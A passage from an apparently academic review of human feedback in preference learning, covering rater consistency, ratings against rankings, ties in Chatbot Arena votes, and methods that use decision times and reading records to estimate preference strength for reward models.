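Researchers also learn nothing about a rater from the number of rounds if they fixed that number in advance. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to tune a virtual hand for touching objects in virtual reality. Half adjusted the four settings themselves and could finish whenever they were satisfied, within an hour. The other half had to test 40 designs proposed by an optimiser, then chose three of the best. The optimiser learned from how quickly and accurately the designers touched targets, and they could not tell it what they liked.

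The optimiser group's designs overshot the target by 1.5 cm on average, against 2.2 cm for the other group (p < 0.05), with no significant difference in speed. Practice may explain some of the difference in accuracy, since each person in the optimiser group completed 1,440 formal trials, while those working alone completed about 450 plus informal tests. The optimiser group also reported less mental effort, but felt much less in control and less as if the designs were their own (both p < 0.001). Satisfaction didn't differ significantly despite the difference in accuracy, whereas in the expertise study satisfaction differed without any clear difference in quality.

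In interviews, most people in the optimiser group said their enjoyment faded in the second half. One wanted to skip designs he was sure wouldn't work. If there had been an "I'm satisfied" button, some might have pressed it at about round 25 because they were tired, and the log would have recorded them as satisfied.

Others were confused when a new design was worse than the one before. Bayesian optimisers are built to test regions where they have little data, which can produce a worse design. A person who doesn't know that may conclude the system is broken. One designer wondered whether his own poor performance had caused the bad proposal.

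### Ratings as moves

Another designer wanted one setting lowered but had no way to ask for it. If ratings are the only control, someone in that position has a reason to exaggerate and overrate a mediocre output because it goes in the right direction.

Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, tested whether people steer an optimiser and whether steering helps. Their 21 participants saw a hilly curve and had to help an optimiser find its highest point without access to the curve. In each round, the optimiser picked a position and the participant gave the curve's height there. The screen also showed the optimiser's current estimate of the curve and how uncertain that estimate was. If the optimiser had found a small hill and was about to search around it, but the highest peak lay further left, a participant could draw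 the search left by overstating the height of a point on that side.

Answers missed the true height by an average of about 20 on a scale where 100 was the largest possible error. All but two participants did better than the same optimiser did when given truthful answers, and the group's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants also improved faster over the rounds, and moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. But some false answers were not strategic, as one of the two who did worse reported sometimes answering at random to see what would happen.

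The conditions were unusually good for steering. Participants could see both the goal and the state of the optimiser, and 18 of them had a technical background. In a small pilot without the display of the optimiser's state, people were much less able to steer. Someone rating summaries can't see where the best settings lie, but they may know that they want shorter summaries. If they rate a short but flawed summary "Excellent" to get more short ones, they are using the rating to steer, and it no longer shows how good they think that summary is.

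Deliberately false ratings complicate any comparison between ratings and behaviour. A rater who steers well with them may answer quickly, finish in few rounds and be happy with the result, all of which would seem to confirm the ratings. If the rater later scores the same summary honestly, the change would look like carelessness.

### Sessions that don't settle

Steering works only if the rater keeps the same goal. Ou describes sessions in which the goal changed, in a thesis chapter based partly on the 2022 paper *The Human in the Infinite Loop*. Two professional 3D artists used an optimiser to simplify models in their daily work for three months. They asked for at least one round of optimisation in 134 sessions, and only 16 of those ended with a satisfactory model. In a laboratory version with 20 people, most of whom had no experience in 3D modelling, 97 of 200 sessions ended with a satisfactory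 model.

Some of the artists' ratings would have misled any optimiser, and more rounds of such ratings add contradictions as well as information. One artist gave two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said he tended to give one model in each round a terrible score and sometimes changed his objective partway through. The other gave full marks to a wheel with a faulty back because he had only looked at the front. He also said that seeing worse models after a partly good one became frustrating. Similar setbacks had confused some of the designers Chan and colleagues interviewed.

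Ou also tested whether ratings rose over time. Among the 79 laboratory sessions that lasted at least four rounds, only four showed a significant rise, and Ou concludes that the loop as a whole was failing. But the test is harsh, because even ratings that rose in every one of four rounds would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant. Many successful sessions had also ended before the fourth round, so the sessions tested were more likely to be ones in which something had gone wrong.

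### Reasons for stopping

Satisfaction, fatigue, high standards and a failing optimiser can each lead to a short session or a long one.

| Reason | Why the session may be short | Why the session may be long |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | An early output was good enough | The first good output came late |
| Fatigue | The rater wanted to be done | Careless answers slowed the search |
| High standards | Nothing on offer looked promising | The rater hoped for something better |
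| Failing optimiser | The outputs were getting worse | The rater kept trying to correct it |

The final ratings help to separate some of these cases. A rater who stops right after calling an output "Excellent" is more likely to be satisfied than one who stops after several rounds of "Poor". But a demanding rater and a failing optimiser can produce the same run of low scores, and a tired rater may give a high score to feel better about stopping. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence of satisfaction. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 per cent of the failures.

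The 3D artists' overall success rate depends on why they stopped some sessions early. Besides the 134 sessions already described, another 415 ended in the first round, before any optimisation, and Ou's success rate excludes them. If the artists stopped those sessions because they already had a good model, 79 per cent of all 549 sessions succeeded. If they stopped because none of the models was usable, 3 per cent succeeded.

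## Ratings against rankings, and first answers against repeats

One of the 3D artists gave two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round, and no behavioural signal could have matched both ratings. Before comparing stated feedback with behaviour, an analyst needs to know how consistent that feedback is. To check, the analyst can ask raters to judge the same outputs in another format or to answer the same question again later.

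### Ratings turned into rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made an early comparison of the two formats, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. Thirteen paid raters scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their judgements. The researchers then turned the ratings into rankings, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4, and two 5s made a tie.

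| Ratings compared with rankings | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Tie by rating, preference by ranking | 27.5% |
| Preference by rating, tie by ranking | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on 59.4 per cent of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58 per cent, but in its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5 as the judge.) About three quarters of these disagreements involved a tie in only one format, and the rest involved reversed preferences.

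Ratings produced ties in 40.8 per cent of pairs, and rankings in 30.9 per cent. The design explains some of this difference. People in the rating group scored one answer at a time, so a tie meant only that two answers happened to get the same score. This was likely because about 80 per cent of the answers scored above 4. The ranking group's tie button was labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which must have discouraged people from pressing it.

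Unrelated ratings and rankings would still have agreed on about 33 per cent of the pairs, given how common each result was. Where both formats produced a preference, the two preferences matched 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

This is poor agreement, but the change of format may not be the reason, because different people did the rating and the ranking. Bansal and colleagues also compared one ranker with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side reported a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and rankings agreed 63.1 per cent of the time. People therefore disagreed about as much when the format stayed the same. The format may still have had some effect, because a single ranker is noisier than a panel of three.

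The large share of ties isn't evidence of a format effect either. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas in the same format and gave the same answer only 44 per cent of the time. They preferred opposite ideas in 10 per cent of cases, and in the other 46 per cent one reported a tie and the other a preference. The sample was small, but the proportions are close to those in the table.

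Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both answers in view. These disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 per cent of 500 pairs, even though both used the same scale. Seeing the answers together may have changed the judgements, or the judgements may have been that inconsistent already.

Raters' explanations give some support to the first possibility. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about "peeling", with strict rules about length and wording. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers separately gave the first one 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules. People who see only one answer have little to judge it against except the instructions,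 while people who see two can also consider which is more interesting. But this is a single example, and the people who compared the answers were not the same people who rated them.

The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference system, the answers chosen by the model trained on rankings won 45.1 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the model trained on ratings won 39.2 per cent. When people rated each answer separately, the model trained on ratings was ahead by less than one point. A system may therefore do well in a test partly because the test uses the same format as its training data.

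### The same people three days later

When the same person answers a question twice, differences in taste between people can't explain a change in the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own chat history, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

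| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Every pair in the table began with a preference, so a later answer of "about the same" counts as a change. The published figures don't separate these answers from reversals, and many of the 24 changes may be answers of "about the same".

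A sample of ten people is too small to show much. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the overall figure would run from 57 to 77 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because one careless person can spoil several comparisons. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce it (p ≈ 0.17). The researchers nevertheless cited the gap as their reason for testing their models only on "much better" judgements. They had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

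Suppose the true rate at which repeated answers agree is 68 per cent, leaving ties aside. If each answer has the same chance of matching the rater's stable preference, that chance is 80 per cent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A behavioural signal that tracked the stable preference perfectly would then match a single recorded answer only 80 per cent of the time. The limit is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in some of the pairs. If raters always gave the same answer on 36 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the rest, repeats would also agree 68 per cent of the time, but a perfect signal could match at most 68 per cent of the answers.

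A signal recorded together with the answer can exceed this limit, because a misreading can affect both the choice and its speed. If behaviour predicts a choice better than the rater's own repeat does, the analyst should suspect such a shared error.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then rated the same pair again later in the opposite order. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the average change was at most a third of a point. A change that small barely affects an average rating, but it can reverse a choice between two close outputs.

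The order of several items can still be more stable than their scores. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that when people judged parts of 50 research articles twice, they reproduced the ranking better than the exact scores. This could happen if someone becomes stricter about everything, which would lower the scores without changing the order.

### Why raters disagree with each other

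Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of paired chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 per cent did. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

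Three of the researchers then looked for causes in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One request was for the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so preferring either one isn't a mistake. The last row covers faulty answers, not rater errors, and some raters may have missed the faults or taken them less seriously than others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that treating it as noise is wrong.

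The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers. Most pairs of long answers differ in length or formatting, so a pair could fit these categories even if the raters had clicked carelessly. Noise alone can also produce a lot of disagreement. If four raters had identical tastes and each picked the answer they actually preferred 80 per cent of the time, they would not be unanimous on 59 per cent of pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 39 per cent in MultiPref, where raters could report ties and slight preferences alone didn't count, but it is large enough to matter. Noise is less likely to explain cases where raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

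Asking raters the same question again can separate taste from noise, because a rater with an unusual but settled taste will give the same unusual answer. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later relabelled some of the texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44, and their agreement with each other was about 0.32. So they had some settled differences, but individually they were also far from consistent.

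### What a tie means in public comparisons

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed language models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these, 18.7 per cent were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad".

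Rating systems for language models usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good, and move their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* by replaying some 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets in order, predicting each result from the votes before it. When they skipped the score changes after draws, predictions improved by 0.5 to 3.0 per cent on average, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help. These percentages are relative, and the absolute gains are small. In one dataset, a Bradley–Terry system's accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent.

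Tang and colleagues found that draws depended more on the question than on the models. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties were clearly more common between closely matched models. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4 per cent, but it was 21.1 per cent where those votes split nearly evenly. Lee probably counted only ties, while Tang and colleagues probably counted "both are bad" votes as draws too. Draws made up 30 to 40 per cent of the votes in their data, which is about the total for both categories, and Lee's rate is much lower. Lee also measured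 closeness by the votes between the two models, whereas Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating.

Similarity between the answers would explain part of both results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports tie rates of 44 per cent for two versions of the same model, 43 per cent for two sizes of the same model and 35 per cent for unrelated models. Related models mostly tied more often even among pairs with similar score gaps, so equal strength isn't the whole reason. Related models presumably give similar answers, as do unrelated models on simple factual questions such as the capital of Australia. When voters did choose between two versions of a model, their votes were more one-sided than the scores predicted. This fits the finding from gambles that people easily spot a small advantage when two options are otherwise alike.

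A rater can correctly judge two answers as tied even though one of the models that wrote them is better. The same problem arises when an optimiser compares settings. Two settings may produce equally good summaries of a simple article but very different summaries of a complicated one, so a tie on the simple article is weak evidence that the settings are equally good.

Saying "both are bad" differs from saying they are equally bad, because a voter can reject two answers and still think one is worse. An interface that offers only "equally good or bad", as in Bansal and colleagues' comparison, doesn't record this difference.

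### Standards that rise

Votes for "both are bad" also show that raters' standards can change while their preference between two models stays the same. Chen and colleagues selected the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and "both are bad" became more common in all of them, rising from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

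Chen and colleagues also found an increase of 2.30 points a month when they compared votes by the same visitor on the same pair of models, so the rise wasn't only due to stricter people joining the site. They identified visitors by network address, which several people may share. Visitors also wrote new prompts each time, so they were judging different answers, and harder questions could explain some of the change. But the increase was still 2.24 points after the researchers adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty. Across all visitors, it was 1.30 points on easy English questions, compared with 1.71 on all questions.

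Chen and colleagues also found that seeing a strong model doesn't make people harsher in their next vote. This is evidence against a brief contrast effect and is consistent with standards that rise slowly as people get used to better systems. The rise took months to show up in these data, so it is weak evidence on whether a rater's standards shift during a session of twenty rounds. Over a long project, though, an unchanged system could receive steadily lower ratings while its results in direct comparisons stayed the same.

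### Telling the causes apart

Most of these studies observe one kind of disagreement and can't fully separate its causes. If the analyst asks again, each cause should produce a different result.

| Cause | Example | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Two summaries both get a 6, but the rater prefers one | A finer scale breaks the tie in favour of the summary the rater prefers |
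| Context | An average summary looks poor beside an excellent one | Its rating falls beside the better summary and recovers without it |
| Changed criteria | The rater starts to care about missing names | Repeated answers shift in one direction and then stay there |
| Noise | The rater skims and misses a sentence | Repeated answers change in both directions, and averaging them reduces the disagreement |
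| Different tastes | One rater likes detail and another likes brevity | Each rater repeats their own answer |

To measure how much the format affects the answers, researchers need to have the same people answer in both formats and repeat each one. Suppose people's ratings and rankings point to the same output 66 per cent of the time. If people choose the same output 68 per cent of the time when they repeat either format, changing the format has made almost no difference. If they do so 95 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement between ratings and rankings comes from the format or the context it creates.

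The direction in which people change their labels can separate noise from changed criteria. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrasing in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those that two people labelled. They gave the same label both times to 61 and 67 of these items respectively. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The second person changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few changes to judge. But this person also used "annoying" more often in a second batch, labelled on a different day, so their threshold may have moved even though the repeats don't show it.

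In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored the same texts twice for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than either person's did with their own first scores. Independent noise wouldn't normally cause this, so the two had probably moved towards a common standard. However, some of the texts had received very different scores at first, and if the researchers chose them for that reason, the two people's scores would have moved somewhat closer anyway.

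A rater's changed answer may also be better than their first. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* points out that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence. The experts in that study agreed with each other slightly more in the second round than in the first, while the non-experts did not. If a rater changes an answer because they now understand the task, the behaviour recorded with the first answer should still be checked against that answer, but the second is the better guide to what they want.

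## Decision time and reading records in preference data

Developers usually collect each comparison only once, so they can't check whether a rater would give the same answer again. But the interface can record how long each answer takes with no extra work, and several research groups have tried to use this time to estimate how strongly raters prefer one output to another. Much of their evidence comes from times simulated with a model of how people decide. These simulations can show whether a method works if people behave as the model assumes, but testing that assumption requires times recorded from real people.

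### Learning one person's preferences

Li and colleagues designed their method for a system that questions one person and has a fixed amount of time to find that person's favourite option. They describe each option by its features and assume that the person's liking is a weighted sum of them. For summaries, the features might be the length and the number of names included. If *x* is the difference in features between two options and *θ* is the list of weights, the preference strength *v* equals *x*·*θ*. The ratio from the drift-diffusion model then becomes

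$$\frac{x\cdot\theta}{b} = \frac{E[Z]}{E[T]}$$

The right-hand side is the average choice divided by the average time, which the system can calculate for each pair. The left-hand side is linear in the unknown weights, so the system can estimate *θ*/*b* by ordinary linear regression. It doesn't need the value of the threshold *b*, because dividing every weight by the same number leaves the order of the options unchanged.

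Suppose someone picks A over B eight times out of eight, taking two seconds on average, and picks C over D eight times out of eight, taking one second. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the second preference looks twice as strong, even though the choices are equally consistent.

In simulations by Li and colleagues, the method that used decision times did best. A strategy that ignored them and asked mostly about options the person likes about equally did worse than giving all questions equal weight. When times aren't used, choices between such options are more informative, but the system has to estimate which options those are, and people answer these questions slowly, so it gets through fewer of them.

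Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three published datasets of choices and decision times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the system's questions. Adding decision times made the system less likely to pick the wrong favourite in all three datasets. However, the simulated decisions always followed the process the method assumes, with no lapses in attention. Li and colleagues warn that decision times from online workers may be unreliable because their attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out the unreliable ones.

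### One answer for each pair

The regression needs several answers to the same pair because it divides one average by another. With a single answer, the ratio is either 1/*T* or −1/*T*, and a very short time makes it very large in magnitude. At *b* = 1, these single-answer ratios average 1.68 for a preference of *v* = 1 and 3.99 for *v* = 3, so the second preference would look 2.4 times as strong as the first when it is actually three times as strong.

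Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this problem by predicting the mean time for each pair from its content, so no pair has to appear twice. They set *b* to 1 and call the predicted mean time *t̂*. The obvious way to learn the preference strength *r* is to minimise (*Z* − *r t̂*)², but then any mistake in the predicted time carries over into *r*. Their loss function adds a correction:

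$$\left(Z - (T-\hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\right)^2$$

Here *r̃* is a rough first estimate of the preference strength, which can come from choices alone.

If the true preference strength is 1, the average choice and the mean time are both 0.76. If the time model instead predicts 0.90 and the first estimate of the preference is 0.80, the simple loss gives a preference of 0.85 and the corrected loss gives 0.97. The corrected loss's remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the time model and the first estimate, so it is small if both are moderate. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

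The gain again depends on preference strength. According to the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues, a method using choices alone would need about 34 times as many answers to match the precision of their method at *v* = 3, 1.8 times as many at *v* = 1, and 3 per cent more at *v* = 0.2.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the choices and times in their experiments. One experiment used images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, but didn't directly use any human judgements of them. They treated the scores of an existing reward model as people's true preferences and used the drift-diffusion model to generate choices and times from those scores. Their method learned the scores more accurately than a method that used only the choices. This shows that the correction works when the drift-diffusion model describes the raters, but it provides no evidence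 that the model describes people looking at pictures.

The method also assumes that every rater has the same preferences and that the analyst knows the non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the non-decision time do little harm, and note that in language tasks this time may depend on the text. The error would not be small if the analyst did not subtract the time raters spend reading.

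### Anonymous raters with different tastes

Echenique and colleagues drop the assumption that raters have the same preferences and estimate the average preference of anonymous raters who each answer only once. Choices alone can give the wrong result for which option the group prefers on average. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer A with a strength of 3, and 60 prefer B with a strength of 1. On average the group prefers A by 0.6, but about 53 per cent of the answers will be for B.

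Their method gives each answer a weight that depends on its decision time, counts answers for A as positive and answers for B as negative, and takes the average. At *b* = 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one after 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one after 1 unit has a weight of 0.16. A few fast answers for A can therefore outweigh a larger number of slow answers for B. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other smooth weighting gives the correct average at every preference strength.

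A stray click after 0.1 units would have a weight of 9. The fastest answers also largely determine the estimate of the threshold that all raters are supposed to share, and the weights depend on that estimate. With the settings the researchers used for 5,000 answers, leaving a constant delay of 0.1 units in the times (0.15 seconds if one unit lasts 1.5 seconds) would raise the estimated threshold from 1 to about 2. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for a constant delay, but reading time is harder to remove because it varies with the text and the rater.

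The researchers tested the method on 13,793 timed choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They drew samples of up to 5,000 choices, discarded the information about who had made them, and estimated how much people cared about money and delay on average. They then compared this estimate with the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.994, while estimates that also used decision times reached 0.998.

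The angle between the estimated and target preferences shrinks from roughly 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is encouraging because the decision times came from people. But the target relies on each person's choices, which can't separate preference strength from caution, so cautious people count for more in the average. The participants also had only two amounts and a delay to consider, far less than a rater reads when comparing two chatbot answers.

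### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes weaker assumptions. It uses only which of a rater's answers were faster, not how many seconds each took. The analyst groups comparisons that should be similar, such as those by the same rater on texts of similar length, and the method treats faster answers within each group as stronger preferences. Speeds can differ entirely between groups.

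Take two comparisons in the same group, and let *s*₁ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected outputs in the faster one and *s*₂ the gap in the slower one. The method trains the reward model to make the following probability as high as possible:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no gap, which the method always ranks last. This encourages the model to score the chosen outputs higher than the rejected ones. If the faster comparison has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the probability is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.22. When a group has only one comparison, only the second factor remains, which is the Bradley–Terry model, so answers without a recorded time can still be used in training.

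Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and decision times. They trained the models on 50 comparisons, divided among five groups that represented raters working at different speeds. The table shows how often the trained models predicted new choices correctly.

| Type of simulation | Choices alone | Times ordered within groups | Times ordered across groups | Times shuffled |
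|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Noise added to choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

Ordering times within groups helped in all three simulations, but by only 1.4 points when the times came from the drift-diffusion model. That model produced the noisiest times and has the most support from psychology.

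Ordering decision times across groups gave lower accuracy than ignoring them. Kaufmann and colleagues write that this version stayed slightly above the baseline, but in their tables it is four to six points below choices alone. Their simulation may exaggerate the problem, because the slowest group often took several times as long as the fastest. Shuffling the times reduced accuracy further. When times contain no information about preference strength, the method learns differences in strength that don't exist.

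### Recorded times for chatbot answers

The most direct test with recorded times used MultiPref, the dataset in which four people compared each pair of chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues picked one of the four judgements for each pair and left out ties. They grouped comparisons by rater and text length, then ordered them two at a time by how long the rater had taken. They also tried ordering them at random, by whether the rater called the preference slight or clear, and by how much the four raters agreed.

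The researchers trained each version of the reward model 30 times, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They tested the models on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two public reward-model tests that use different prompts and answers from those in MultiPref.

| Information used in training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Choices and a random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
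| Choices and decision time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Choices and stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Choices and agreement between raters | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Adding decision time lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 5.4 points, about as much as adding a random order did. We would expect this drop if decision time had little to do with preference strength and the method made the model fit it anyway, so the drop isn't evidence that quick answers reflected weak preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that decision time was not a useful signal in this dataset.

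The training method, not the decision times, improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs. Accuracy rose from 70.9 to 72.4 per cent when the times were used, but it also rose to 72.2 per cent with a random order. Training on choices alone for two passes through the data instead of three gave 74.2 per cent.

Using the stated strength of preferences raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.1 points, so a useful gain is still possible. The test also left some of the strength ratings unused. The method paired each "slight" preference with a "clear" one, and because "slight" was more common, a third of the comparisons had no partner and contributed only the choice itself.

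Agreement between raters produced a clear gain of 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues report that with agreement scores, the model needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs to match the final score it reached with choices alone. But each agreement score requires four judgements, so 70 pairs require 280 judgements, compared with 100 for one judgement on each of 100 pairs. Agreement is useful if a developer already collects several judgements per pair, but unlike decision time, it otherwise requires extra judgements.

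The test also shows that the method can use good information about preference strength. Using the agreement scores as probabilities in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model instead produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The failure with time is therefore more likely due to the recorded times than to the method.

### Why time failed

Besides choosing an answer, MultiPref raters said how clear their preference was, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra steps hid the link between time and preference strength. A rater might choose in a few seconds and then spend a minute on the other questions. Strong preferences could take longer to record than weak ones if raters have more to say about them.

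In the earlier example of a 20-second reading time, the weaker preference got the slower answer in only about 55 per cent of cases. If the time added by the extra questions has a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the figure drops to about 51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a random order.

Kaufmann and colleagues found correlations in the data that are consistent with this. Within a typical rater's answers, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement between raters. With a correlation that weak, if someone answers one pair faster than another, the faster pair has more agreement in about 53 per cent of cases. The correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05 among texts of similar length, because people took longer over long answers and agreed about them slightly less often.

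Agreement among raters is an imperfect measure of how strongly one rater prefers an option. Someone with a strong but unusual taste may answer quickly on a pair that divides the other raters. A fairer check would compare each rater's decision time with whether that rater called the preference "slight" or "clear".

The extra questions are a plausible explanation, but reading alone might be enough to hide the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest testing the method where raters only choose between two answers. A good experiment would randomly assign raters to this simple task or to the full MultiPref form, with the same pairs in both groups. In the full form, the interface should record when the rater chooses as well as when they finish. If the extra questions hide the signal, time should become useful in the simple task, and perhaps also in the full form when the analyst measures it only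 up to the choice. If time isn't useful in either group, reading or differences in how people decide would be a better explanation.

Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the standard preference datasets for language models did not yet log response times. MultiPref is a partial exception because it records time, but only the total for the whole form. None of the four research groups tested its method on recorded times for a simple choice between two language-model answers.

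### What raters read before choosing

A small dataset called PreferRead comes closer to the simple task, because its raters explained their choice only after making it. It also records what they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed people a prompt and two chatbot answers as blurred text, which they had to move the mouse over to read. The 300 participants judged ten pairs each, so that three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

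The interface logged when the mouse entered and left each piece of text. The researchers used this log to calculate reading times for individual words, discarding stops shorter than 0.16 seconds or longer than four seconds. They also excluded the 1.9 per cent of trials in which someone had read less than a tenth of the words. A person can look at one place while the mouse is in another, but de Langis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mouse tracking gave results close to those from eye tracking. Unlike eye tracking, mouse tracking works on an ordinary computer at home.

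In 54 per cent of trials, people went back to a section they had already read. De Langis and colleagues counted a return only if the person spent at least one second there.

| Section | Share of trials in which people reread it |
|---|---|
| Answer they chose | 38.4% |
| Answer they rejected | 25.4% |
| Prompt | 26.1% |

According to the abstract, people rarely returned to the prompt, but they did so about as often as they returned to the rejected answer. Of the people who reread anything, 74 per cent went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that these people were checking their decision before submitting it. Button placement may also have contributed if people had to move the mouse across the chosen answer to select it, though the one-second minimum should exclude most of these crossings.

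De Langis and colleagues found no link between how much people reread and how similar two answers were in meaning, as measured with a language model. We might still expect people to reread more when answers are hard to tell apart, since answers can be similar in meaning but not in quality. Two answers may make the same points with one containing an obvious mistake, or say different things and be equally helpful.

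Agreement between raters was higher when they reread sections, and lower when they read for longer or took longer paths between sections. The results for rereading and path length seem to conflict, since every return to a section makes the path longer. Raters may return once to confirm a decision, but go back and forth several times when they can't decide. An analyst who only counted moves between sections would lump these two behaviours together.

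The reading-time result is in the direction the drift-diffusion model predicts if disagreement reflects weak preferences. The researchers measured reading time per word, so the result isn't simply due to longer texts taking longer to read. The result also somewhat supports the idea that the extra questions in MultiPref hid a link with time. But with 3,000 judgements, even a correlation as small as the one in MultiPref would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that reading time is useful for training.

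Ten judgements per person are also too few to learn much about someone's usual speed. The blurred text changes the task, because people have to work to uncover each line. This may make them read more carefully or encourage them to stop early.

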